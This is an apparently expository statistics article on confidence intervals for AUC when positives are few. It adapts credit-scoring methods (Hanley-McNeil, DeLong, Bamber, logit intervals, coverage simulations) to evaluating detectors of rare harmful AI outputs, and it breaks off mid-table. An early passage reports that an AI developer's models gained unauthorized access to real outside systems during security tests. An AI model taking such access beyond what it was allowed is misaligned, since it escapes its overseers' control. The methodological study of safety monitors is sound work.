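# Confidence intervals for AUC with few true positives: credit-scoring methods applied to detectors of rare harmful AI outputs

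## AUC, the accuracy ratio and what a confidence interval promises

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a score separates two kinds of case. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case of the rare kind ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen case of the common kind, with ties counted as one half. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a score that separates the two kinds completely has an AUC of 1. Banks use the AUC, or a rescaled version called the accuracy ratio, to check how well their credit scores separate future defaulters from borrowers who will repay. Developers of AI systems use it to check whether a classifier gives harmful model outputs higher scores than benign ones.

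Both groups often have to estimate the AUC from a handful of rare cases. A confidence interval is the usual way to show how far such an estimate may be from the true value, but the common intervals rely on approximations that work best in large samples. Credit-risk researchers have studied how well those intervals perform with five, ten or twenty defaults, and a developer with five confirmed harmful outputs faces much the same statistical problem.

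### Few positives, many negatives

A detector of harmful outputs is a classifier that scores each output of an AI model, with a higher score meaning that the output is more likely to be harmful. Many detectors are themselves language models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", but *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a continuous score from the probability that the model gave to the first token of its answer. In a test, the harmful outputs are the positives and the benign outputs are the negatives.

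Negatives are easy to collect because nearly any output picked at random is one, but positives can be extremely rare. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after learning that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which one of the company's Claude models then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

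Less extreme harms are still rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. A reviewer would have to read about 50,000 random messages to expect five of this kind. The model presumably answers some of these well, so harmful replies are even rarer. The company added that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

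Credit validation has the same imbalance. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks that meet certain conditions may use their internal ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold, so they and their supervisors need ways to check those ratings. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, observed that a typical wholesale portfolio has no more than 1,000 borrowers and may well yield fewer than 20 defaults in a year. Pooling many years would give more defaults but would make it harder to tell how well the score works now. A developer who pools harmful outputs from several years has a similar problem, because the older outputs came from earlier models.

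### From scores to the AUC

An invented test set has 5 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs, with no tied scores. The detector ranks 0, 2, 10, 40 and 300 benign outputs above the five harmful ones, respectively. The last three columns of the table give the results of flagging every output that scores above an alarm threshold set just below the score of that row's harmful output.

| Harmful output | Benign outputs ranked above it | Placement value | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of all outputs flagged |
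|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 1.0 | 0.303 |

The detection rate is the share of positives that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of negatives that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Credit scores usually run the other way, with low values for risky borrowers, so a bank flags the cases below its threshold, but the curve is otherwise built the same way.

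The area under this curve is also a count of pairs. Lower the threshold past one output at a time. Each harmful output moves the curve up by 1/5, and each benign output moves it to the right by 1/1,000. Every step to the right therefore adds a strip of area 1/1,000 wide, and the height of the strip is the share of harmful outputs that rank above the benign output in question. Adding up the strips gives the share of all harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful output ranks higher. With m positives and n negatives,

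estimated AUC = (pairs in which the positive ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n).

AI researchers interpret AUC the same way. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), for example, defines its AUC as the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one.

The detector gets 352 of the example's 5,000 pairs wrong, so the estimated AUC is 4,648/5,000 = 0.9296. The placement value of a positive is the share of negatives that the detector ranks below it, with ties again counting one half. The estimated AUC is also the average of the placement values, (1 + 0.998 + 0.990 + 0.960 + 0.700)/5 = 0.9296.

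Written this way, the estimate is an average of five numbers. The fifth output has by far the largest effect, accounting for 300 of the 352 misordered pairs. The estimate would have been 0.987 if the testers had never found that output, and 0.891 if they had found a second one just like it.

Each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within either the positives or the negatives, so the true AUC does not depend on how common positives are. A tester can combine every known positive with any convenient number of negatives and still estimate the same AUC, provided that each sample is representative of its class. This helps when positives are scarce, and *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses AUC as its default measure. However, AUC does not show how many false alarms a detector raises for each true one. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of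 Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

### The accuracy ratio

Credit analysts often start from a different curve, the cumulative accuracy profile (CAP). Its vertical axis is again the detection rate, but its horizontal axis is the share of all cases, positive and negative, that the score flags. The last column of the table gives this share. If a score carries no information, its CAP follows the diagonal, because the riskiest-looking 10% of cases contain about 10% of the positives. The CAP of a perfect score rises in a straight line until it has captured every positive, then stays level.

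The accuracy ratio, or AR, is the area between the score's CAP and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect CAP and the diagonal. A short derivation connects this ratio to the AUC, and so to pairs of cases. Let p be the share of positives among all cases.

1. The area under the CAP is the probability that a random positive outranks a random case from the whole pool. With probability p that other case is also a positive, and the chance of outranking it is ½ by symmetry. With probability 1 − p it is a negative, and the chance is the AUC. The area is therefore p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC.
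2. The diagonal has an area of ½ beneath it. Subtracting this leaves (1 − p) × (AUC − ½).
3. For a perfect score the AUC is 1, so the same expression becomes (1 − p)/2.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives AR = 2 × AUC − 1.

The share p cancels, so the accuracy ratio does not depend on how many borrowers defaulted. The shape of a CAP does depend on this, which makes it risky to compare the curves of two portfolios by eye. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, interprets the accuracy ratio without using a curve, as the probability that the score orders a random pair correctly minus the probability that it orders the pair wrongly. In the example this is 0.9296 − 0.0704 = 0.8592.

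Because the relation is linear, results about one measure carry over to the other. An AUC interval from 0.80 to 0.98 becomes an accuracy ratio interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The interval's width and the standard error both double, but so does the length of the scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The true accuracy ratio lies inside the converted interval exactly when the true AUC lies inside the original one, so a simulation that tests AUC intervals on loan data also tests accuracy ratio intervals. The conversion also helps when reading the credit literature. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) reports that accuracy ratios in practice are commonly between 50% and 80%, which correspond to AUCs between 0.75 and 0.90, with the caveat that such figures depend strongly on the portfolio and the number of defaulters.

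### Why ties count one half

Ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, but common when a bank sorts its borrowers into seven or seventeen rating grades, or when a language model rates outputs from 1 to 10. A detector that gives every output the same score has no power to discriminate, so its AUC should be 0.5. Half credit for ties gives that value, while full credit would give 1 and no credit would give 0.

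How ties are counted can make a large difference to a working detector's AUC. Suppose a detector labels each output only "safe" or "unsafe", catches 80% of harmful outputs and flags 10% of benign ones. It orders 72% of harmful-benign pairs correctly, ties on 26% and gets 2% wrong. Its AUC is 0.72 if ties count as wrong, 0.98 if they count as correct and 0.85 if they count as half correct. The last figure is also the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join neighbouring points.

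Tasche's 2009 paper shows that the accuracy ratio can also be wrong if its definition ignores ties. If 10% of borrowers default and one grade contains all of them and nobody else, the uncorrected formula gives this perfect rating system an accuracy ratio of 1.11 instead of 1. Giving ties half credit corrects this and makes AR = 2 × AUC − 1 hold for any score, coarse or fine. The formula in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) instead counts a pair only when the harmful case scores strictly higher, which makes no difference for continuous scores but understates the AUC for coarse ones.

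### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The figure 0.9296 describes five particular harmful outputs, but a developer wants to know the true AUC, meaning the value over the whole population from which the test cases came. Another draw of 5 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs from that population would give a different estimate. The standard error approximates the standard deviation of the estimates across repeated draws, using only the one sample in hand.

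When positives are few, their number largely determines that spread. A thousand benign outputs are enough to estimate each placement value closely, with an error of about 0.014 for the output at 0.700. But the five placement values differ by as much as 0.3, and adding more benign outputs would not increase their number. The Basel Committee study gives upper limits for the width of a 95% interval when the true AUC is 0.75 and defaulters are the smaller group. The limit is 0.54 with 10 defaults, 0.24 with 50 and 0.08 with 500. An interval that includes 0.5 does not rule out that the score ranks no better than chance.

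A confidence interval is a range that a procedure computes from the sample, often the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The procedure's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. That percentage describes the procedure over repeated samples, not any single range. If a developer calculates a range of 0.80 to 0.98, the true AUC either lies in it or does not.

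Two methods for computing a 95% confidence interval can give noticeably different ranges from the same data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example for recall, another name for the detection rate. With 30 positives and an estimated recall of 0.88, the textbook (Wald) interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996, while the Wilson interval, whose centre is shifted towards one half, runs from 0.719 to 0.955. In Anglin's simulations, the least accurate methods were the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap interval, which recomputes the measure on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. Their coverage was sometimes far below 95%.

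The Wilson interval suits detection rates but not AUC, because its formula assumes independent trials. The 5,000 pairs in the example are not independent, since each of the five harmful outputs appears in 1,000 of them. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, uses Wilson intervals for detection and false alarm rates because they keep their stated coverage at its sample sizes. It uses a bootstrap interval for the AUC.

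Measuring an interval's coverage requires the true AUC, which is known in a simulation but not for a single real test set. Tasche drew artificial credit scores from two normal distributions whose true AUC is 0.716, with 5 to 50 defaulters and 250 survivors in each sample. Tasche then counted how often each kind of interval contained 0.716.

A confidence interval is valid if its actual coverage matches its stated level for the population its user says it describes. The two can differ when the sample is small or when cases are dependent. The usual formulas assume independent cases, which the Basel Committee study calls questionable for credit losses, especially those in the same year. Even if the calculation is correct, coverage can be wrong because the sample represents a different population. OpenAI selects some of its test conversations because they are likely to elicit bad responses, and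 it warns that error rates on them do not represent average production traffic. A 95% interval computed from such conversations could have the correct coverage for the AUC on hard cases and still miss the AUC on ordinary traffic far more than 5% of the time.

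## Hanley-McNeil, DeLong and related intervals

Most intervals for the AUC are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) describes five intervals of this form, which differ only in how they estimate the standard error. The choice matters a great deal when there are few positives. For the detector with 5 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs and an estimated AUC of 0.9296, two of the best-known formulas give standard errors of 0.058 and 0.079.

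### Where the variance comes from

Take a single harmful-benign pair and score it 1, ½ or 0, as in the count behind the AUC. On average the score equals the true AUC, here called A. An individual pair departs from A for three reasons, and the departure is the sum of three parts:

- a, the placement value that the harmful output would have against all possible benign outputs, minus A;
- b, the share of all possible harmful outputs that would outrank the benign output, minus A;
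- c, whatever remains for that particular pair.

Each part averages zero, and the three are uncorrelated. The estimated AUC is the average score over all m × n pairs, but those pairs contain only m separate values of a and n separate values of b. With Va, Vb and Vc for the variances of the three parts,

variance of the estimated AUC = Va/m + Vb/n + Vc/(m × n).

The first term comes from the positives and the second from the negatives. The third is usually tiny because it is divided by the number of pairs.

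An analysis of variance on the 5,000 pairs in the example gives Va = 0.0167, Vb = 0.0050 and Vc = 0.0471. The positives contribute 0.003337 to the variance, the negatives 0.000005 and the leftover part 0.000009, so the five harmful outputs account for over 99% of the variance. If Va, Vb and Vc stayed the same, test sets of other sizes would have the following standard errors.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error of the AUC |
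|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.018 |

Going from 100 benign outputs to a million lowers the standard error by about 0.001. Five more harmful outputs lower it by 0.017.

Real loan data follow the same pattern. Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003), in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, tested three scoring models on German company accounts held by the Bundesbank. For one model the standard error was 0.0620 with 10 defaulters, 0.0377 with 20, 0.0227 with 50, 0.0204 with 100 and 0.0063 with about 825. Multiplying each figure by the square root of the number of defaulters gives a value between 0.16 and 0.20, although the number of non-defaulters ranged from 400 to roughly 200,000.

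### What the formulas assume

The decomposition and the intervals built on it need four conditions.

- The cases are independent of one another. If two harmful outputs come from the same prompt template, their values of a are probably similar, and dividing Va by m makes the variance look too small.
- Each class has one fixed distribution of scores, and the test cases are random draws from it. The detector must also stay fixed. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, point out that the usual intervals describe one fitted model and leave out the extra uncertainty from training it on a finite sample.
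- The numbers of positives and negatives are fixed in advance. A tester who labels 10,000 random outputs controls only the total, and Kampf and colleagues derive a different variance for that case.
- The estimated AUC varies approximately normally from sample to sample. The variance formula does not need this condition, but the multiplier 1.96 does.

With five positives, it is doubtful that the AUC estimate is approximately normally distributed. In *Testing rating accuracy* (2003), Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche give about 50 defaults as a rule of thumb for relying on normality. The distribution is also skewed when the AUC is near 1, because the estimate has much more room to fall than to rise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, saw this skew in simulations and proposed a check based on independent pairs.

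Their check calculates how many separate harmful-benign pairs, with no output used twice, would give the same standard error. If fewer than 5 of those pairs are expected to be misordered, a symmetric interval is unsuitable. In the example, 5,000 pairs give an AUC of 0.9296 with a standard error of 0.058, which corresponds to about 19 independent pairs, since 0.9296 × 0.0704/0.058² ≈ 19. About 1.4 of those would be misordered, so a symmetric interval is unsuitable by this criterion.

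### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil were writing for radiologists, who needed a standard error that they could calculate without special software. They took the exact variance for scores without ties from earlier work by Donald Bamber:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n).

Q1 is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative. Q2 is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. The formula is the earlier decomposition in another notation. A positive with placement value V outranks two random negatives with probability V², so Q2 is the average of V². The average of V is A, so Q2 − A² is the variance of the placement values, Va. In the same way, Q1 − A² is Vb.

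A tester can estimate Q1 and Q2 from the data, but someone planning a study has no data yet. For that purpose Hanley and McNeil gave two short expressions that need only an expected AUC:

Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A).

The formulas for Q1 and Q2 are exact when the scores of both classes follow negative exponential distributions starting at the same point, with the positives more widely spread. Suppose that a negative's score exceeds x with probability e^(−x) and a positive's with probability e^(−rx), where r is less than 1. A positive then outranks a negative with probability A = 1/(1 + r), and two positives both outrank the same negative with probability Q1 = 1/(1 + 2r). Eliminating r gives Q1 = A/(2 − A). A similar integral gives Q2.

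For the example, the short expressions give Q1 = 0.8685 and Q2 = 0.8957, while A² = 0.8642. The calculation is then

1. A(1 − A) = 0.065;
2. (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) = 4 × 0.0043 = 0.017;
3. (n − 1)(Q2 − A²) = 999 × 0.03153 = 31.497;
4. variance = 31.579/5,000 = 0.00632.

The standard error is 0.0795 and the 95% interval runs from 0.774 to 1.085. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, an analyst can cut the upper limit back to 1 without affecting coverage. Engelmann and colleagues' 99% intervals for portfolios with ten defaulters end at 1.0000.

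Hanley and McNeil justified the exponential shortcut by arguing that, for a given AUC, the shape of the distributions has very little effect on the standard error. In their main example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 51 of them from patients with disease. The standard error was 0.032 with Q1 and Q2 computed from the ratings, 0.031 with the shortcut, and 0.030 with a full maximum likelihood fit of two normal distributions.

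That agreement requires classes of similar size. At an AUC of 0.93, the exponential model gives a larger Q2 − A² and a smaller Q1 − A² than a model with two normal distributions of equal spread. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, these differences partly cancel, and the exponential model's standard error is about 10% larger than the normal model's. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, nearly all of the variance comes from the Q2 − A² term, and the standard error is about 0.055 under the normal model and 0.079 under the exponential model.

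The standard error also depends on which class the exponential model gives the long tail. In Hanley and McNeil's version, it is the positives. At the example's AUC, half of the positives would outrank all but about one in 10,000 negatives, but 5% would rank below the median negative. Reversing the model, so that the positives are closely bunched and the negatives widely spread, keeps the same AUC but swaps the values of Q1 and Q2. The standard error for 5 positives and 1,000 negatives would then be only 0.030.

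Robert Newcombe's modification replaces both m and n in the numerator with their average, which gives Q1 and Q2 equal weight and makes the choice of direction irrelevant. Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, compared several methods and recommended a modified Hanley-McNeil interval for continuous scores. Cho and colleagues found that a denominator of m × n makes the variance too small, so their version also changes the denominator to (m − 1)(n − 1), which gives 0.067 for the example. But equal weights are a compromise when one class is 200 times larger than the other, because nearly all the sampling variation comes from the smaller class.

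### DeLong's estimator

Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published their method in 1988 for comparing several ROC curves measured on the same cases. For a single curve, it reduces to two sample variances. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, compares the method with the Bamber and Hanley-McNeil formulas.

1. Compute the placement value of each positive.
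2. For each negative, compute the share of positives that outrank it, counting ties as one half.
3. Find the sample variance of the m placement values, dividing the sum of squared deviations by m − 1. Call it S10.
4. Find the sample variance of the n shares, dividing by n − 1. Call it S01.
5. The estimated variance of the AUC is S10/m + S01/n.

The example's placement values are 1.000, 0.998, 0.990, 0.960 and 0.700. Their deviations from 0.9296 are 0.0704, 0.0684, 0.0604, 0.0304 and −0.2296, and the squared deviations sum to 0.0669. Dividing by 4 gives S10 = 0.01673, and dividing that by 5 gives 0.003346.

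Of the 1,000 benign outputs, 700 rank below all five harmful ones and so have a share of 1. Another 260 have a share of 0.8, 30 have 0.6, 8 have 0.4 and 2 have 0.2. These shares also average 0.9296. Their sample variance is S01 = 0.01442, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.000014.

The total variance is 0.003361, of which the five positives contribute 99.6%. The standard error is 0.0580, and the 95% interval runs from 0.816 to 1.043.

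*Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1997) connects the placement values to the jackknife, which estimates variance by recomputing a statistic with one case left out at a time. In the example, the AUC without the fifth harmful output is 0.987. Five times the full AUC minus four times the reduced AUC is 4.648 − 3.948 = 0.700, which is the fifth output's placement value.

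DeLong's method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions and handles ties without adjustment. However, it must estimate the variance of the placement values from the observed positives. The fifth output accounts for 79% of the sum of squared deviations. If the testers had not found it, the standard error would have been 0.0095, one-sixth as large, and the interval would have run from 0.968 to 1.006. If every positive outranks every negative, the estimated variance is zero.

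### Bamber, Mann-Whitney and Sen

The estimated AUC is the Mann-Whitney statistic divided by the number of pairs, so statisticians had studied its variance long before DeLong's paper. Engelmann and colleagues use an unbiased estimator that they base on Bamber's article of 1975:

variance = [P + (m − 1)B1 + (n − 1)B2 − 4(m + n − 1)(Â − ½)²] / [4(m − 1)(n − 1)].

Here Â is the estimated AUC and P is the share of pairs without a tie. B1 is the probability that two different positives fall on the same side of a random negative, minus the probability that they fall on opposite sides of it. B2 is the same quantity for two negatives and a random positive. In the example, P = 1, B1 = 0.7448 and B2 = 0.7916, which gives a variance of 0.003351 and a standard error of 0.0579, compared with DeLong's 0.0580.

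Engelmann and colleagues describe DeLong's expressions as equivalent to their own, and for most purposes the two are interchangeable. They differ slightly because of the leftover part c. A positive's placement value includes some of the variation in c because it is measured against only n negatives, and a negative's share does too because it is measured against only m positives. DeLong's sum therefore counts Vc/(m × n) twice, while Bamber's estimator counts it once, which makes DeLong's variance 0.000009 larger in the example.

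Kampf and colleagues show that DeLong's interval is identical to the Mann-Whitney interval that Pranab Sen derived from work he published in 1960. Authors had cited the two under separate names without noticing they were the same, and one earlier study compared their performance.

The name "Hanley-McNeil" can refer to either of two calculations, one that estimates Q1 and Q2 from the data and one that uses the shortcut. In the example, the first gives a standard error of 0.052 and the second gives 0.079, so anyone reporting a Hanley-McNeil interval should explain how they obtained Q1 and Q2. DeLong's standard error is 0.058. It is higher than 0.052 mostly because DeLong's method divides the squared deviations by 4 instead of 5, a difference that would hardly matter with 100 positives. Stata's *roctab* command uses DeLong's standard error by default and offers Bamber's and Hanley-McNeil's as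 options.

Cleves compared the three methods on simulated data with 10 to 150 cases in each class and 5,000 samples per setting. For continuous scores, the methods gave similar results with 25 or more cases per class. With 10 per class, all three tended to underestimate the true standard deviation when the classes were far apart, and none was consistently best. For scores with four to eight levels, Hanley-McNeil always gave larger estimates than the other two and often overestimated the true standard deviation. Every simulation had equal class sizes, so the results don't cover a detector with five positives and a thousand negatives.

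### An interval on the logit scale

A symmetric interval can extend past 1 because it treats the AUC as if it could take any value. One remedy is to compute the interval on a scale without limits and then convert the endpoints back. The logit of A is ln(A/(1 − A)), which rises without limit as A approaches 1. A small change in A changes the logit by about 1/(A(1 − A)) times as much, so the standard error grows by the same factor. The limits on the logit scale are

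ln(A/(1 − A)) ± 1.96 × SE/(A(1 − A)),

and the inverse function e^x/(1 + e^x) turns each limit x back into an AUC.

In the example, the AUC estimate of 0.9296 has a logit of 2.581. On the logit scale, DeLong's standard error is 0.0580/0.0654 = 0.886, and the limits are 0.844 and 4.317. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from 0.699 to 0.987, extending 0.230 below the estimate and 0.057 above it.

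Kampf and colleagues recommend the logit transformation for their proposed interval, and the transformation works equally well with DeLong's standard error. Hanley and McNeil had made a similar adjustment using a different method. In their CT example, they compared the symmetric interval (0.845 to 0.965) with an exact binomial interval for 100 independent pairs (0.824 to 0.951).

The logit interval does not correct a poor standard error. Without the fifth harmful output, the interval would run from 0.947 to 0.997, which excludes the AUC of 0.9296 estimated from all five. The formula also cannot be used when the estimated AUC is exactly 1, because the logit is then infinite.

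### Why the intervals differ

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hanley-McNeil, Q1 and Q2 from the data | 0.052 | 0.828 to 1.031 |
| Bamber | 0.058 | 0.816 to 1.043 |
| DeLong (the same as Sen) | 0.058 | 0.816 to 1.043 |
| Newcombe's modification, Cho and colleagues' version | 0.067 | 0.798 to 1.061 |
| Hanley-McNeil, exponential shortcut | 0.079 | 0.774 to 1.085 |
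| DeLong on the logit scale | 0.058 before conversion | 0.699 to 0.987 |

DeLong and the exponential shortcut use different estimates of how much placement values vary among harmful outputs. DeLong uses the standard deviation of the five observed values, which is 0.129. The exponential model derives the standard deviation from the AUC alone, which gives 0.178 here. Dividing each by the square root of 5 gives almost exactly the two standard errors in the table.

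Neither figure is clearly better for a sample this small. A standard deviation computed from five numbers is unreliable, especially when one of them accounts for most of it. The exponential figure is steadier because it depends only on the estimated AUC. It would have fallen only to 0.040 if the testers had missed the fifth output. But it is right only if harmful outputs have the long tail that the model assumes, and five cases are far too few to check that.

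The two DeLong intervals differ only in how they convert the same standard error into limits. Their lower limits are still 0.117 apart, a larger gap than between DeLong and the exponential shortcut. A developer who needs a minimum AUC of 0.80 would accept this detector using the symmetric interval but reject it using the logit interval. With several hundred positives and an AUC around 0.8, the choice of interval would hardly affect the result.

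### Intervals for the accuracy ratio

The accuracy ratio (AR) equals 2 × AUC − 1, so the logit interval of 0.699 to 0.987 for the AUC becomes 0.399 to 0.974 for the AR, and DeLong's standard error doubles to 0.116. Engelmann and colleagues' separate formula for the variance of the AR is their AUC variance formula multiplied by four.

Some statistical packages report the accuracy ratio as Somers' D, a measure of rank correlation. Burakov (2026), in *The Gini–Bayes Connection*, finds that both measures equal 0.4395 for an invented portfolio of 115 borrowers in five rating bands, 20 of whom defaulted. A standard error reported for Somers' D therefore applies to the accuracy ratio too, if the package divides by all pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, including ties.

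Burakov's portfolio also shows how DeLong's method works with coarse grades. Of its 1,900 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, 351 are tied. The single defaulter in the safest band has a placement value of 0.121, and the five in the riskiest band each have 0.974. DeLong's standard error is 0.061 for the AUC and 0.123 for the accuracy ratio, which gives the accuracy ratio a 95% interval of 0.199 to 0.680. The 20 defaulters contribute 83% of the variance, even though non-defaulters outnumber them by less than five to one.

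### Parametric ROC models

Another response to scarce defaults is to assume a shape for the scores in each class and estimate only a few parameters. If the scores are normal, with means μ1 for positives and μ0 for negatives and standard deviations σ1 and σ0, then

AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0)/√(σ1² + σ0²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst estimates the two means and standard deviations and puts them into the formula. A bootstrap over the cases then supplies the interval. The estimate uses the distances between scores as well as their order, so it can extract more information from each positive.

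In *Analytic Models of the ROC Curve*, Satchell and Xia (2006) derived parametric ROC models for normal, exponential, logistic and Weibull scores, intended for samples with few defaulters. They simulated normal, exponential and Weibull scores and compared the parametric intervals with ordinary nonparametric ones. The following results are averages over 50 samples per setting, each with 20 defaulters and 1,000 non-defaulters.

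| Score distribution | True AUC | Nonparametric width | Parametric width | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.609 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 4.4% |
| Normal | 0.814 | 0.232 | 0.216 | 7.0% |
| Exponential | 0.667 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 9.5% |
| Exponential | 0.800 | 0.146 | 0.133 | 8.8% |
| Weibull | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.227 | 6.6% |
| Weibull | 0.750 | 0.168 | 0.165 | 1.8% |

The gain is modest. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, so a 7% reduction has the same effect as adding about three defaulters to 20, and the largest reduction has the same effect as adding between four and five. By comparison, increasing the number of defaulters from 20 to 100 cut the nonparametric width in the second row from 0.232 to 0.112.

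These comparisons also favour the parametric approach, because Satchell and Xia fitted the same family of distributions that had generated the scores. An analyst with real scores has to guess the family. Even with the right family, the Weibull estimates from 20 defaulters had slightly larger average errors than the nonparametric ones, which Satchell and Xia attribute to the difficulty of estimating the parameters from a small sample. They report the intervals' widths but not their coverage, and a narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the true AUC often enough.

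The assumption would be hard to defend for a detector of harmful outputs with only five positives. Four of the example's harmful outputs rank near the top and one ranks below 300 benign outputs. That pattern could come from a single distribution with a long tail or from two kinds of harm, one of which the detector barely detects. Fitting a normal curve to all five would treat them as one kind. The result would also depend on whether the analyst used probabilities or their logarithms as scores, even though that choice doesn't change the ranking or the ordinary AUC estimate.

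Satchell and Xia's exponential simulations can also be used to check the Hanley-McNeil shortcut. Low credit scores mean high risk, so in these simulations the defaulters' scores are closely bunched and the non-defaulters' scores have the long tail, the reverse of Hanley and McNeil's model. At an AUC of 0.8 with 20 defaulters and 1,000 non-defaulters, the shortcut would give an interval 0.235 wide, while the average nonparametric width was 0.146. Two analysts who both assume exponential scores and agree on the AUC could therefore report very different intervals, depending on which group they assume has the long tail.

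### Van der Burgt's four variance methods

Credit analysts have also developed variance formulas for the accuracy ratio. Marco van der Burgt's *How accurate is the accuracy ratio in credit risk model validation?* compares four of them by simulation. One uses numerical integration, two assume specific score distributions, and one uses a correlation to obtain an equation that does not depend on the distribution.

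The unknown quantities in the variance, Q1 and Q2, can be computed by integration because both are areas. Q1 is the area under the curve that plots the square of the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Q2 is the average, over the positives, of the squared share of negatives ranked below them. With a finite sample, both integrals become sums, which in the example are 0.8786 for Q1 and 0.8775 for Q2. The exponential shortcut uses only the AUC and gives 0.8685 and 0.8957.

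In van der Burgt's simulations, numerical integration gave the best estimates of the variance. The distribution-independent equation gave reasonable estimates but left out higher-order effects that vary with the score distribution. These effects matter when defaults are scarce. The normal and exponential models above both have an AUC of 0.93, but with five positives their standard errors are 0.055 and 0.079. An equation that depends only on the AUC and the class sizes would give the same standard error for both.

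## How often the intervals contain the true AUC when positives are few

With five positives, 95% confidence intervals have contained the true AUC in as few as 73% of simulated samples. Earlier tests on real loan data looked more reassuring, but they used only a few samples.

### Subsamples from a large loan portfolio

Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche had enough defaults in their full Bundesbank data to estimate an AUC very closely. They tested Altman's Z-score, a bankruptcy formula built from accounting ratios (AUC 0.72), and a logistic regression model (AUC 0.84). They then drew three random portfolios of 500 borrowers and calculated two 95% intervals for each score, the usual symmetric one based on the normal distribution and a bootstrap one from 25,000 resamples.

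| Defaulters | Score | Normal interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50 | Z-score | 0.635 to 0.774 | 0.633 to 0.771 |
| 50 | Logistic | 0.705 to 0.849 | 0.703 to 0.845 |
| 20 | Z-score | 0.602 to 0.790 | 0.602 to 0.787 |
| 20 | Logistic | 0.703 to 0.898 | 0.695 to 0.886 |
| 10 | Z-score | 0.504 to 0.889 | 0.500 to 0.865 |
| 10 | Logistic | 0.732 to 0.978 | 0.722 to 0.952 |

All twelve intervals contain the AUC from the full data, and the two methods' endpoints never differ by more than 0.03. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the normal approximation can work even for small portfolios, but advised having about 50 defaults before relying on it.

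This is weak evidence about coverage. If the normal interval's true coverage were only 80%, six independent intervals would still all contain the true value 26% of the time. These six are even weaker evidence because two came from each portfolio, so they are not independent.

Agreement between the DeLong and bootstrap intervals adds little evidence that either is right, because both methods estimate spread from the same positives. In the example with five harmful outputs, DeLong's lower limit rises to 0.968 if the testers miss the one that the detector ranked low. The bootstrap's lower limit could hardly fall below 0.960, the lowest placement value among the other four, because every resample would draw its positives from those four alone. The two intervals would agree closely, and both would exclude 0.93, the AUC estimated from all five.

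### A simulation with a known AUC

A simulation avoids these problems because the true AUC is known. In Tasche's simulation it was 0.716. For each number of defaulters, Tasche generated 100 samples and computed two intervals for each sample, a normal interval and a bootstrap interval based on 999 resamples. A second simulation used 17 rating grades instead of continuous scores and had almost the same true AUC, 0.714. The table shows how many of each set of 100 intervals contained the true AUC.

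| Defaulters | Normal, continuous scores | Bootstrap, continuous scores | Normal, 17 grades | Bootstrap, 17 grades |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 88 | 82 | 81 | 74 |
| 10 | 87 | 86 | 91 | 88 |
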